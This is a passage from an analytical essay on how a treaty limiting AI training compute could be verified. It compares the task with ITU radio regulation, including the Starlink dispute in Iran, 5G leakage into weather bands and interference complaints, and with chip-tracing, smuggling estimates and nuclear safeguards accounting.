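| A trains in secret | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither now gains by cheating on a partner that complies. But if A thinks B will cheat, A does better by training too. Let r be A's estimate of the probability that B will comply. A expects 3r from keeping to the limit and 2r + (1 − r) from training in secret, so it complies only if r is at least one half. Stein recognised that states with compatible aims may still need assurance that the others will comply, and gave extradition treaties as an example of how they get it. Checks on compute would be easier to agree on in this situation, because both sides would want to show that they were complying.

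Fear of AI would do less to make countries comply with a system of national shares. It might stop a government from approving an exceptionally large training run, but it would give a country with a quota of 100,000 chips little reason not to use 110,000 for ordinary work.

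## Radio breaches that the affected state cannot see or locate

Some radio breaches are almost as hard to notice as a secret training run. Stray transmissions can spoil weather forecasters' and astronomers' measurements without anyone realising. Iran, by contrast, knows that people on its territory are using satellite terminals without a licence, but it can't find most of them.

### Starlink terminals in Iran

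SpaceX's Starlink satellites provide internet access through a dish about the size of a computer monitor. The company first offered the service in Iran in 2022, and Iran's government has never licensed it. Users don't need a local telecoms provider, so the government has no wire to cut, the satellite expert Jonathan McDowell told Michigan Public (2026).

Iran's complaint to the ITU is about unauthorised use of Starlink, not interference. A Starlink dish transmits upwards in a narrow beam at around 14 GHz, so very little of its signal reaches a direction finder on the ground, and search teams have to get close to locate it. Iran has told the Board that the terminals are small and portable and that its territory is vast and difficult. In February 2026 it said it lacked the equipment to locate all the terminals.

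Iran relies on three rules. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations forbids private transmitters without a government licence. Resolution 22 applies this principle to ground terminals that transmit to satellites. These terminals may operate only with the permission of the state where they are, and the notifying administration must limit their use to authorised terminals "to the extent practicable". A state that reports unauthorised terminals must do what it can to stop them, and the notifying administration must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible". Resolution 25 requires states that license global satellite systems for personal communication to make sure people use them only in countries that have authorised them. Norway argued that Resolution 25 covered only frequencies below 3 GHz. The Board disagreed because the resolution's operative paragraphs don't mention any frequencies.

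Norway is involved because it notified the Starlink filings to the ITU. The United States was originally an "associated administration", a label that the Board later said carried no obligations. By March 2026 the United States had become a notifying administration too, because it had brought into use other frequency assignments that support Starlink.

### Who has to find the terminals

The Board first considered the case in March 2023. According to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, Iran then submitted measurements showing that a terminal on its territory could connect to a network abroad. Iran said people had imported terminals illegally and were using subscriptions registered to foreign addresses. Starlink disabled the terminals that Iran identified, but others kept working. Iran wanted all of them switched off, and in February 2026 it asked the Board to start suspending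 Starlink's frequency assignments.

According to ASL19's *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's letter* (2026), Norway accepts that unlicensed terminals may break Article 18 but says no rule requires it to shut down service across a whole territory. Its operator told Norway that it would be impracticable to check whether every terminal in the world had been taken somewhere unauthorised. The United States calls the problem smuggling and says Iran should deal with it at its borders. It also accuses the Board of rewriting what states agreed. The 2027 radio conference will discuss unauthorised terminals, and the United States argues that states wouldn't need that discussion if the duties already existed.

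The Board had good evidence that Starlink could do more. Users who connected from Iran received a warning in English and Persian, so the system could evidently detect their location. Starlink had also cut off service by location in other countries. In November 2025 the Board noted that the company had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals in "a given area". It didn't name the area, but the number matches the one SpaceX had announced the previous month for terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

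Under the Board's reading of Resolution 22, once a state reports unauthorised transmissions, the notifying administration and the operator must act, even if the state can't say where the terminals are. Otherwise a state could get help only with terminals it had already found. The operator doesn't have to track every terminal or remove a country from its satellites' coverage. But if it can locate and disable terminals remotely, the Board says, compliance could involve doing that. The Board rejected Norway's reading and asked it again to comply, although ASL19, an advocacy group, describes the Board's conclusions as consistent with Norway's position.

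The Board admitted in 2025 that the requirement was implied rather than explicit, so Norway and the United States can reasonably argue that they never agreed to a blanket shutdown. But it is much harder to see how they have cooperated "to the maximum extent possible" while the operator left a working tool unused. On the text alone, the Board's reading is more convincing.

### What the terminals mean to Iranians

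Many Iranians use Starlink terminals to get around censorship. The authorities shut down the internet on 8 January 2026 during anti-government protests, and ASL19 says they had done so 17 times before. Israel Hayom's *Report Trump administration secretly smuggled Starlink terminals to aid Iran protesters* (2026) says tens of thousands of people are thought to have terminals, even though possession can mean several years in prison. Officials have searched homes and rooftops for the terminals.

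Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Free Starlink in Iran as Internet Blackout Persists* (2026) reports that SpaceX waived its subscription fee in Iran during the blackout. Alp Toker of the monitoring group NetBlocks said in Al-Monitor's *Iranians tap Musk's Starlink skirt internet blackout, sources say* (2026) that the service was "patchy, but still there". Some specialists suspected jamming. Alexandre Vallet, head of the Bureau's space department, mentioned reports of Iranian jamming to the Board and said international law didn't strictly prohibit it.

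Later, during a near-total blackout of more than a month, Iranians used Starlink to share information about the government's crackdown and air strikes. Police arrested 46 people and seized 139 devices, according to *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet* (Prinsloo and Newman, 2026). Even if the country had only 20,000 terminals, 139 would be less than 1 per cent of them.

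Iran's ambassador told the ITU in January that terrorists were using Starlink to coordinate sabotage. ASL19 replies that no credible independent source has reported such attacks in connection with the protests. Iran has also told a UN meeting that Starlink's operation in Iran violates its sovereignty and amounts to unauthorised military use, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Starlink in Crosshairs of Iran, Russia at UN Space Confab* (2026). The sovereignty complaint has some substance. The New Arab's *US smuggled thousands of Starlink terminals to Iran* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, the United States covertly sent about 6,000 terminals into Iran. The Board was asking for such terminals to be switched off at the time.

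If Norway and the United States had done what the Board asked, they would have cut off people who were trying to tell the world about a violent crackdown. Resolution 22 makes the legality of a terminal depend on permission from the government that shut down the internet, and it doesn't provide for weighing the harm of cutting those people off.

### A breach without a penalty

In March 2026 the Board concluded that Norway was not complying with Article 18 or either resolution. It also concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequency assignments, because nothing in the Radio Regulations allows suspension for breaking Resolution 22. According to ITU, one member, Mr Fianko, said the Board had used all the tools it had. The Board had already tried publicity by having the Bureau post the case on a public web page, despite concerns from Norway and the United States.

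The Board repeated its requests and its conclusion about suspension in July (ITU, *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion*, 2026). Neither Norway nor the United States had replied to the Board. The Board will describe the difficulties with Resolution 22 in its report to the 2027 conference, where some states want to spell out what notifying administrations must do.

At the same July meeting, the Board cancelled the register entry for BLMIT-1, a Chinese satellite network that the Bureau had questioned under No. 13.6. China lost the entry because it did not respond and that rule provides for cancellation, while Norway faced no consequences for its own silence.

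Vallet told the Board that the Bureau doesn't usually need to intervene over unauthorised terminals. Typically, an operator sells a legal service in a country and some people connect without authorisation. The operator could lose money and reputation, so it wants to stop them as much as the government does. SpaceX has no legal service in Iran to protect, and it chose to waive the fees there.

### When only the supplier can see

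A government could have similar trouble finding rented compute. Suppose a treaty counted compute against the country whose company used it, and a company in Brazil secretly rented 20,000 chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. Brazilian inspectors could visit every data centre in Brazil without finding those chips. But the cloud provider would have the company's account and a record of the chips and hours it paid for.

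Chip-location software wouldn't help Brazil much here, because it would correctly show the chips in Malaysia. Brazil would need the provider's records, and the United States would decide whether the provider had to hand them over. It would probably be keen to force disclosure if the customer were a front for a Chinese developer, but might be less keen if the customer were an ally's intelligence service.

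A compute treaty should therefore be more explicit than Resolution 22. It could require a supplier to search its records within a fixed number of days of a credible report, and require the supplier's home government to enforce this. It would also need to state what happens if the government fails to enforce it. A phrase like "to the extent practicable" lets the supplier and its government judge their own efforts.

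The events in Iran are also a reason not to switch chips off automatically when a government complains. The government might want to silence a news organisation or stop an opposition group from using AI. Even giving it the supplier's records could be dangerous, since Iran's government could have used a list of Starlink terminals to find and arrest their users. The supplier could instead report to the register's staff, who would look only for large clusters and pass on nothing about small users. This would be easier for compute than for Starlink, because a treaty on frontier AI does not need to cover someone with a single chip.

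### Bands where nobody may transmit

The Radio Regulations prohibit all transmissions in certain bands so that scientists can listen to natural radio waves. These passive bands include 1,400–1,427 MHz and 23.6–24 GHz. Anything warmer than absolute zero gives off faint radio noise, and a radiometer measures the strength of that noise to work out how warm its source appears. The power it receives is:

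P = k × T × B

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the apparent temperature in kelvins and B is the bandwidth in hertz. With a bandwidth of 200 MHz, a transmitter that adds about 2.8 × 10^-15 watts raises the reading by one kelvin. A basic radiometer records only the total power, so it can't separate the transmitter's contribution from natural warmth.

Weather satellites use the 23.6–24 GHz band to measure water vapour, which emits strongly at nearby frequencies. The sea looks cold to a radiometer at these frequencies, so a warmer reading there normally means more vapour in the air. Interference can therefore make the air seem more humid than it is, and a forecast that uses the reading starts from the wrong conditions. Forecasters can discard an impossibly high temperature, but an error of a fraction of a degree looks like ordinary weather.

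Radio astronomers have been misled in a similar way. From 1998 the Parkes telescope in Australia picked up occasional bursts that partly resembled signals from deep space. Astronomers took until 2015 to trace them to the observatory's own microwave ovens, which released a short pulse when someone opened the door before the oven had finished.

### The 24 GHz dispute

The 2019 radio conference, in Sharm el-Sheikh, opened the band from 24.25 to 27.5 GHz to 5G mobile networks. This band starts only 250 MHz above the passive one, and transmitters always leak a little power into neighbouring frequencies. States disagreed about how much leakage to allow. They expressed the limits in decibels relative to one watt (dBW), a scale on which every drop of 10 means a tenth of the power. For base stations, the main figures were:

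| Limit or proposal | Leakage into 200 MHz of the passive band | In milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| American domestic rule at the time | −20 dBW | 10 |
| Agreed for stations in use by 1 September 2027 | −33 dBW | 0.5 |
| Agreed for stations brought into use later | −39 dBW | 0.13 |
| European position before the conference | −42 dBW | 0.06 |
| World Meteorological Organization's recommendation | −55 dBW | 0.003 |

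US agencies disagreed about how much the leakage would harm forecasting. In May 2019 Neil Jacobs, then acting head of the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, told Congress that forecasters could lose about 77 per cent of their data from passive microwave instruments if leakage reached the level the United States allowed. He said this could make forecasts up to 30 per cent less accurate. The Federal Communications Commission, which was selling 5G licences in the band for about $2 billion, disputed the study behind these figures. Like the wireless industry, it argued that the study ignored how 5G antennas aim narrow beams at their users.

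A rough calculation shows why the limits matter even though half a milliwatt sounds harmless. Suppose a base station leaks that much evenly in all directions, and a satellite 830 km overhead has an antenna that strengthens signals from below 3,000 times. At a wavelength of 0.0126 metres, the satellite receives:

0.0005 W × 3,000 × (0.0126 ÷ (4π × 830,000))² ≈ 2.2 × 10^-18 W

This raises the reading by about 0.0008 of a degree. Thirteen such stations would add a hundredth of a degree, roughly the most that the ITU's protection criterion for these instruments allows, and about 1,300 would add a whole degree. Each reading covers an area about 50 km wide, which could include an entire city. Real stations mostly point towards the ground and may leak less than the limit, so the real effect is probably smaller.

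Each operator in this example could be obeying the rules. A forecaster who suspected interference couldn't tell which stations had caused it, or ask a government to switch off one offender. The conference had to prevent the harm by limiting the equipment.

### What the SMOS satellite found

In November 2009 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched SMOS, a satellite that measures soil moisture and the saltiness of the sea from natural radio emissions at 1,400–1,427 MHz. Wet soil looks colder than dry soil at these frequencies. Interference makes the ground look warmer, and therefore too dry, though stronger interference is easier to recognise.

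SMOS soon revealed hundreds of sources of interference, many of them in Europe, southern Asia and the Middle East. Some transmitters were operating illegally inside the band, while others, including radars, were leaking into it from neighbouring frequencies. The strongest produced temperature readings far higher than natural ground could. Because SMOS makes images instead of taking a single reading, its scientists could locate many of these sources to within a few kilometres by comparing several passes.

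ESA had no power to switch off the transmitters, so it sent their locations to national authorities. About a year after launch, those authorities had shut down roughly half the sources in Europe. Progress in parts of Asia and the Middle East was much slower. As with Starlink, someone outside the country could show where the offending equipment was, but the country's government decided what to do about it.

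SMOS scientists use software to flag suspicious readings, but it may still miss a faint transmitter that makes a field look slightly drier. Nobody had set out to catch illegal transmitters, so some may have operated for years before a satellite with a sensitive enough receiver happened to pass overhead.

### Limits at the source

Manufacturers can test a base station's leakage in a laboratory before selling it, and other stations of the same design should behave in much the same way. Regulators can therefore act before the leakage harms anyone. The closest equivalent for compute would be a hardware limit, such as Scher and Thiergart's proposal to restrict the connections between groups of 128 chips. An inspector could test the restricted connections before a data centre opened. A ban on training dangerous models is harder to build into equipment, because the operator chooses what the chips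 do.

Source limits also cover only the emissions that rule-makers anticipated. In 2023 astronomers using LOFAR, a European radio telescope, reported that electronics in Starlink satellites were leaking radio noise between 110 and 188 MHz, a range that includes a band protected for radio astronomy. International rules set no specific limit on this leakage, which was separate from the satellites' intended transmissions. A cap on connections between chips could have a similar gap if developers found ways to train with less communication, as they have already begun to do.

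The 24 GHz limits also let base stations in use by September 2027 keep leaking at the higher level for as long as they operate. A treaty that exempted chips already sold would create the same problem, though probably for less time, since chips become outdated faster than base stations.

A limit on each base station doesn't restrict how many stations there are, and thresholds for compute have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Ten thousand separate clusters of 15 would contain 150,000 H100s, more than the 104,000 chips that each ITU member would get in an equal split, but none of the clusters would appear in the register. The draft would count clusters that worked together as one, but somebody would first have to discover the connection.

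## Finding compute that nobody registered

A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed could reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in a month:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

With the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, it would take 12 days. The site would need a megawatt or two, about as much power as 1,100 American homes use. To find it, investigators would have to notice the building, trace the chips or hear from someone who worked there.

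Scher and colleagues rate how useful different kinds of evidence would be for checking on another country. Their ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these methods against a government that was hiding something.

| Evidence | Smallest cluster for which it is "very useful", in H100-equivalents | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10,000 | Nobody in the country concerned |
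| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 | Power companies, unless the supply is visible from above |
| Inspections of suspect sites | 100 | The host government |
| Chip production and sales records | 16 | Manufacturers, distributors and their governments |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | An insider, and a country willing to protect them |
| Interviews and human intelligence | None, but "somewhat useful" down to 16 | Staff and the host government, for interviews |

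The two methods that need the least cooperation stop being reliable well above 1,000 chips.

### Looking for buildings

According to Scher and colleagues, a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually covers a lot of land, has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve heavy electricity users. Governments might also share electricity data more willingly than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. Inspectors could then visit any site with unexplained consumption.

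A power draw of one or two megawatts needs little explanation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the world had about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and another that over 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went on work other than AI. A list of buildings with enough power for 1,000 H100s would therefore consist mostly of buildings with no unregistered AI compute. The list would also get longer as chips become more efficient. The work they do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same training run would need only a quarter of the power.

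Construction records can help date a building and estimate its size. But they depend on what local officials require and publish, and a building permit doesn't list the chips installed later.

### What outsiders could tell about Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about a fourteenth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate relies on commercial satellite images and public sources.

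Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings. Cottier and Bye calculated from the type, size and number of cooling units that these four could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

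The next step was to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a record of the site's development, also notes cars parked outside one building. It concludes that three buildings were operating by August 2026 and expects the fourth to start in late December, three months after the local government's announcement about its completion.

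Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter service four months after Huawei sells them. Epoch AI also allowed for empty racks by using the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district, about 76 per cent. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to roughly 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. That would be about 11 per cent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which they consider plausible.

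The estimate's 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If China declared 50,000, this evidence couldn't show that it was lying, because 50,000 falls within that range. Yet if the true number were 81,000, the undeclared 31,000 could perform 10^24 operations in less than a day.

Guessing the wrong chip could lead to an even larger error. The three working buildings use an estimated 170 megawatts. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, as at OpenAI's site in Abilene, that would be enough for 85,000 Nvidia GB200s, or more than 210,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei is unlikely to have filled its flagship site with a competitor's chips, but an inspector who didn't know who owned a building couldn't assume that.

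Horinger was not a secret either. Work began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei's own documents describe the servers. Epoch AI's method is a good way to check a declaration about a large, well-known site, but it gives little reason to think outsiders would find a small secret one.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. They think a government could probably hide a group of 5,000 chips, which would need only about 6 megawatts. Chips are also closer to what the treaty would regulate. Some data centres run classified government networks and contain no AI chips, so demanding access to every large site would cause political trouble for little benefit. The chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch. They would still monitor data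 centre construction, which they think might be enough for domestic regulation, where the people breaking the rules have fewer resources than a government.

Online notes to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe an even narrower bottleneck. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies also dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The notes suggest monitoring the production of this memory and of the main processors, and then packaging, testing and server assembly. The large amount of memory also distinguishes AI chips from phone chips made with some of the same processes.

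Inspectors could compare the numbers at each stage. If a factory delivered enough processors for 500,000 chips and the packaging company shipped 495,000, someone would have to account for the other 5,000. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to admit the inspectors, and companies would have to open their sales records. To protect commercial secrets, Scher and colleagues would let international inspectors check only samples of those records.

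Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to trace, although concentrated ownership helps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their inventories would cover most of it. If the same share applied to Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips, other owners would hold almost 6 million.

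Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate every cluster of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents within ten days of the treaty taking effect, and every cluster above 16 within two years. The ten-day target assumes that governments have prepared well beforehand, but it still looks very optimistic given how long American investigators have taken to uncover smuggling.

### Chips that got away

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

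The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each seems to sell, which gives about 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both methods depend heavily on what journalists happened to find.

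The biggest unknown is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips. If half of the 280,000 chips in the reported cases reached China, an 80 per cent detection rate would imply a total of 175,000 smuggled chips, and a 10 per cent rate would imply 1.4 million.

Trade records offer other clues. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in about six months of procurement by Chinese universities and research institutions. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the problem.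 Such documents can show that a smuggling route exists, but not much about how many chips pass through it.

Much of this evidence exists because selling the chips is legal inside China. Dealers can advertise, and buyers have less reason to keep purchases out of official records. If China joined a treaty that banned unregistered chips, these sources would probably disappear. Chinese officials would then have a duty to look for the chips themselves, but that would help only if their own government wasn't the buyer.

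In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that he had helped to stage "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

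The company's own checks apparently failed too. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege these were also dummies. According to the indictment, a recording shows Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers the night before the government inspection. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its co-founder, one of the three defendants, has pleaded not guilty.

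An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can therefore be badly misled. It would be safer to switch the machines on and have each chip sign a message with its secret key, as it would for a location check.

Export controls are not an entirely fair test of chip tracing, because nobody systematically tracked each chip after its sale during those years. Epoch AI also points out that detection is easier than interception, since catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Discovering those shipments later helps correct a register, but it is less useful for enforcing a limit on training, because chips that went missing two years ago could already have been used for many forbidden runs.

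### Chips made in China

Export records don't cover chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even so, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s. One per cent of them could reach a limit as low as 10^24 operations in just over four days.

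Large Chinese projects would still be visible from orbit. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), for example, describes plans for at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at one data centre. Inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories to count the chips that went elsewhere. China would presumably demand the same access to the factories that supply Nvidia.

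Without that access, outsiders could estimate Huawei's maximum output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which its chips need and which is scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This is good evidence that China could not secretly match Nvidia's production, but it can't rule out a few thousand extra chips.

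### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide a training run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. Together in one place, those chips would draw about 120 megawatts and be easy to see, but each of the 20 sites would draw only about 6 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a government set on breaking the agreement could afford to do this even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive.

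The best argument for tracing chips is that dividing a cluster among 20 buildings doesn't change the number of chips missing from the register. Tracing helps less if the developer uses registered chips. All 100,000 could be where the register lists them, and inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing to discover that they were training one model.

Scher and Thiergart also consider that someone could pool large numbers of gaming processors, which a register of AI chips might leave out. They expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice. Adding those processors to the register would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers, which would seriously invade their privacy to guard against a fairly remote risk.

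### Insiders, intelligence and inspections

More sites usually mean more people who know about them. Suppose each person involved in a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 33 per cent (1 − 0.98^20), and with 200 it is 98 per cent. This calculation is too optimistic because it treats their decisions as independent, when a government can choose loyal staff and frighten them all in the same way.

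Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect governments to sign such a treaty only if many people are worried about AI, in which case some of those working on a secret project would probably be worried too. That is plausible for a ban on superintelligence, but an engineer seems less likely to risk prison to report that their country has 10,000 more chips than its quota.

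Whistleblowers also need somewhere safe to go. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had worked in sensitive fields. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments might see the payments as bribes for whistleblowers to betray their country.

Inspectors could interview researchers, technicians and suppliers and look for contradictions in their accounts. How well this works depends on whether people can lie undetected, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology. Intelligence agencies can recruit agents or intercept messages without the other country's permission, but they may not want to reveal how they know something, which makes their claims hard for others to check. The draft by Scher and colleagues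 would create an office to receive such information in confidence, but it wouldn't oblige any state to spy.

Someone usually has to visit the site to confirm a suspicion, whatever raised it. The draft borrows "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection of any place under another member's control. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have been reluctant to make a public accusation that an inspection could fail to support. A register's permanent staff could request visits routinely, so that each one looked less like an accusation.

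A host government might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself, so inspectors could report a violation even if they never entered the site.

Nuclear inspectors have had to deal with undeclared sites too. In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. After the secret work was discovered, states drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. Uranium enrichment can leave tiny particles, which inspectors can collect with a cloth. Computing leaves nothing similar, so inspectors who arrived after the chips had gone would learn much less.

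### The smallest breach a register could promise to detect

Suppose factories made five million AI chips a year and inspectors could account for all but 1 per cent of them. That would leave 50,000 missing. If they were H100s, the table shows how long they would need for a forbidden run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, compared with what better tracing would leave:

| Share unaccounted for | Missing chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
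|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Some of the missing chips would have broken, and others would belong to companies with poor records. But the register's staff couldn't tell these apart from chips that a government had taken for a secret data centre, and the number missing would grow each year unless someone found them.

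If smugglers have taken 3 per cent of the world's AI compute to China, losing track of only 1 per cent would be an improvement on today. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some 50,000 chips may therefore be missing at this one company, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

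The IAEA bases nuclear safeguards on a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also sets time limits, and inspectors aim to detect diversion within about a month if the material is ready to use in a weapon.

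The equivalent for compute would be the number of chips that could finish a forbidden run before inspectors found them. If inspectors needed 90 days, the number would again be about 320 H100s for a limit of 10^24 operations and 32,000 for a limit of 10^26.

With 50,000 chips missing, the register could guarantee detection only of runs above about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. To support a limit of 10^24, no more than 320 of the year's five million chips could go missing, or about one in 16,000.

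Even nuclear inspectors can't always detect the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium, which is 8 kg, by accounting alone. They take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there at the end. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A standard error of 1 per cent in the annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kg. They therefore also use cameras and seals, and measure the material more often.

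Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in solution. Inspectors have to measure the plutonium, which always involves some error, but they can count chips one by one, as they already do with nuclear fuel assemblies. Poor records, breakage and theft would cause most of the gaps, and stricter rules could reduce all three. One chip in 16,000 is still a very demanding standard for equipment that passes through several companies and countries.

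Better algorithms would also keep reducing the number of chips needed to pose a danger, whereas 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was decades ago.

If inspectors could trace 99.9 per cent of new chips, states could count on the register to detect runs of more than about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. They could still ban smaller runs, but would have to rely on someone reporting them.

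## Taking a complaint to a decision and enforcing it

When someone reports a hidden data centre, a government still has to accuse the country that hosts it, and somebody has to decide whether the accusation is true. Radio authorities handle accusations of interference under Article 15 of the Radio Regulations. The procedure works well when the accused government has no strong reason to let the interference continue.

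### From a report form to the Board

In early 2026 France complained that someone was pirating one of its communications satellites. Pirates send their own transmissions through gaps between the signals a satellite relays, which can disturb the paying customers on either side. France traced the transmitter to Iraq.

ITU's *Interferences*, the text of Article 15, says that an administration should whenever possible give full particulars of an interference case on the form in Appendix 10, including the frequency, strength and timing of the unwanted signal. ITU's *Harmful Interference / Infringement* explains that a separate form, in Appendix 9, is for infringements of the ITU's treaties.

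If a transmitter in Algeria drowned out a Spanish station for listeners in Morocco, Morocco would normally inform Spain, and Spain would take the complaint to Algeria. Morocco could go straight to Algeria if the interference affected a safety service or a ground station that works with satellites. Monitoring stations or operators can also deal with one another directly if their governments agree. Everyone involved should consider practical solutions, such as changing frequency, adjusting an antenna or taking turns on the air.

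The accused administration must acknowledge the complaint as soon as possible, but doing so doesn't count as admitting responsibility. If the interference continues, the complaining administration can formally report it as an infringement and ask the Bureau for help, enclosing the technical details and copies of the correspondence. If the Bureau can't resolve the case, the case can go to the Board.

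Iraq never acknowledged France's complaint, but it did act, and the interference stopped on 27 February 2026, before the Board met. Few complaints reach the Board. ITU counted 460 communications about interference and other infringements in the period before the Board's March meeting, though some of them probably concerned the same interference. The Board discussed only a handful of cases at that meeting.

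The Board struggles when governments disagree about the facts. Britain complained that transmissions from China were disturbing BBC shortwave broadcasts. China monitored three of the frequencies and said it had heard only the BBC, whose signals it traced to Madagascar and Oman. An international monitoring campaign could have helped, but it requires at least three stations to listen at the same times for three weeks. The last campaign, in 2021, found interference on only about 70 per cent of the frequencies it checked. The Board instead asked both sides for more information. ITU reported in July that Britain had then monitored the one frequency still in dispute every day from 26 March and heard no interference, but nobody established which government had been right.

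### Safety services and arbitration

Article 15 is stricter about frequencies used for distress calls and flight safety, which need "absolute international protection". Governments have promised to act immediately when they learn of harmful interference on these frequencies. An administration whose station disturbs any safety service must investigate promptly, do whatever is necessary to stop the interference and respond in good time. For other services, an administration's only explicit duty to reply is to acknowledge the complaint.

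States can also take a dispute to arbitration under Article 56 of the ITU Constitution. Each side appoints an arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the decision is binding. But a government that expects to lose can stall by not appointing anyone. An optional protocol lets the ITU's Secretary-General make the appointment after three months, but only if every state in the dispute has joined the protocol. No state appears to have used either route, perhaps because the winner would still have no way to enforce the decision.

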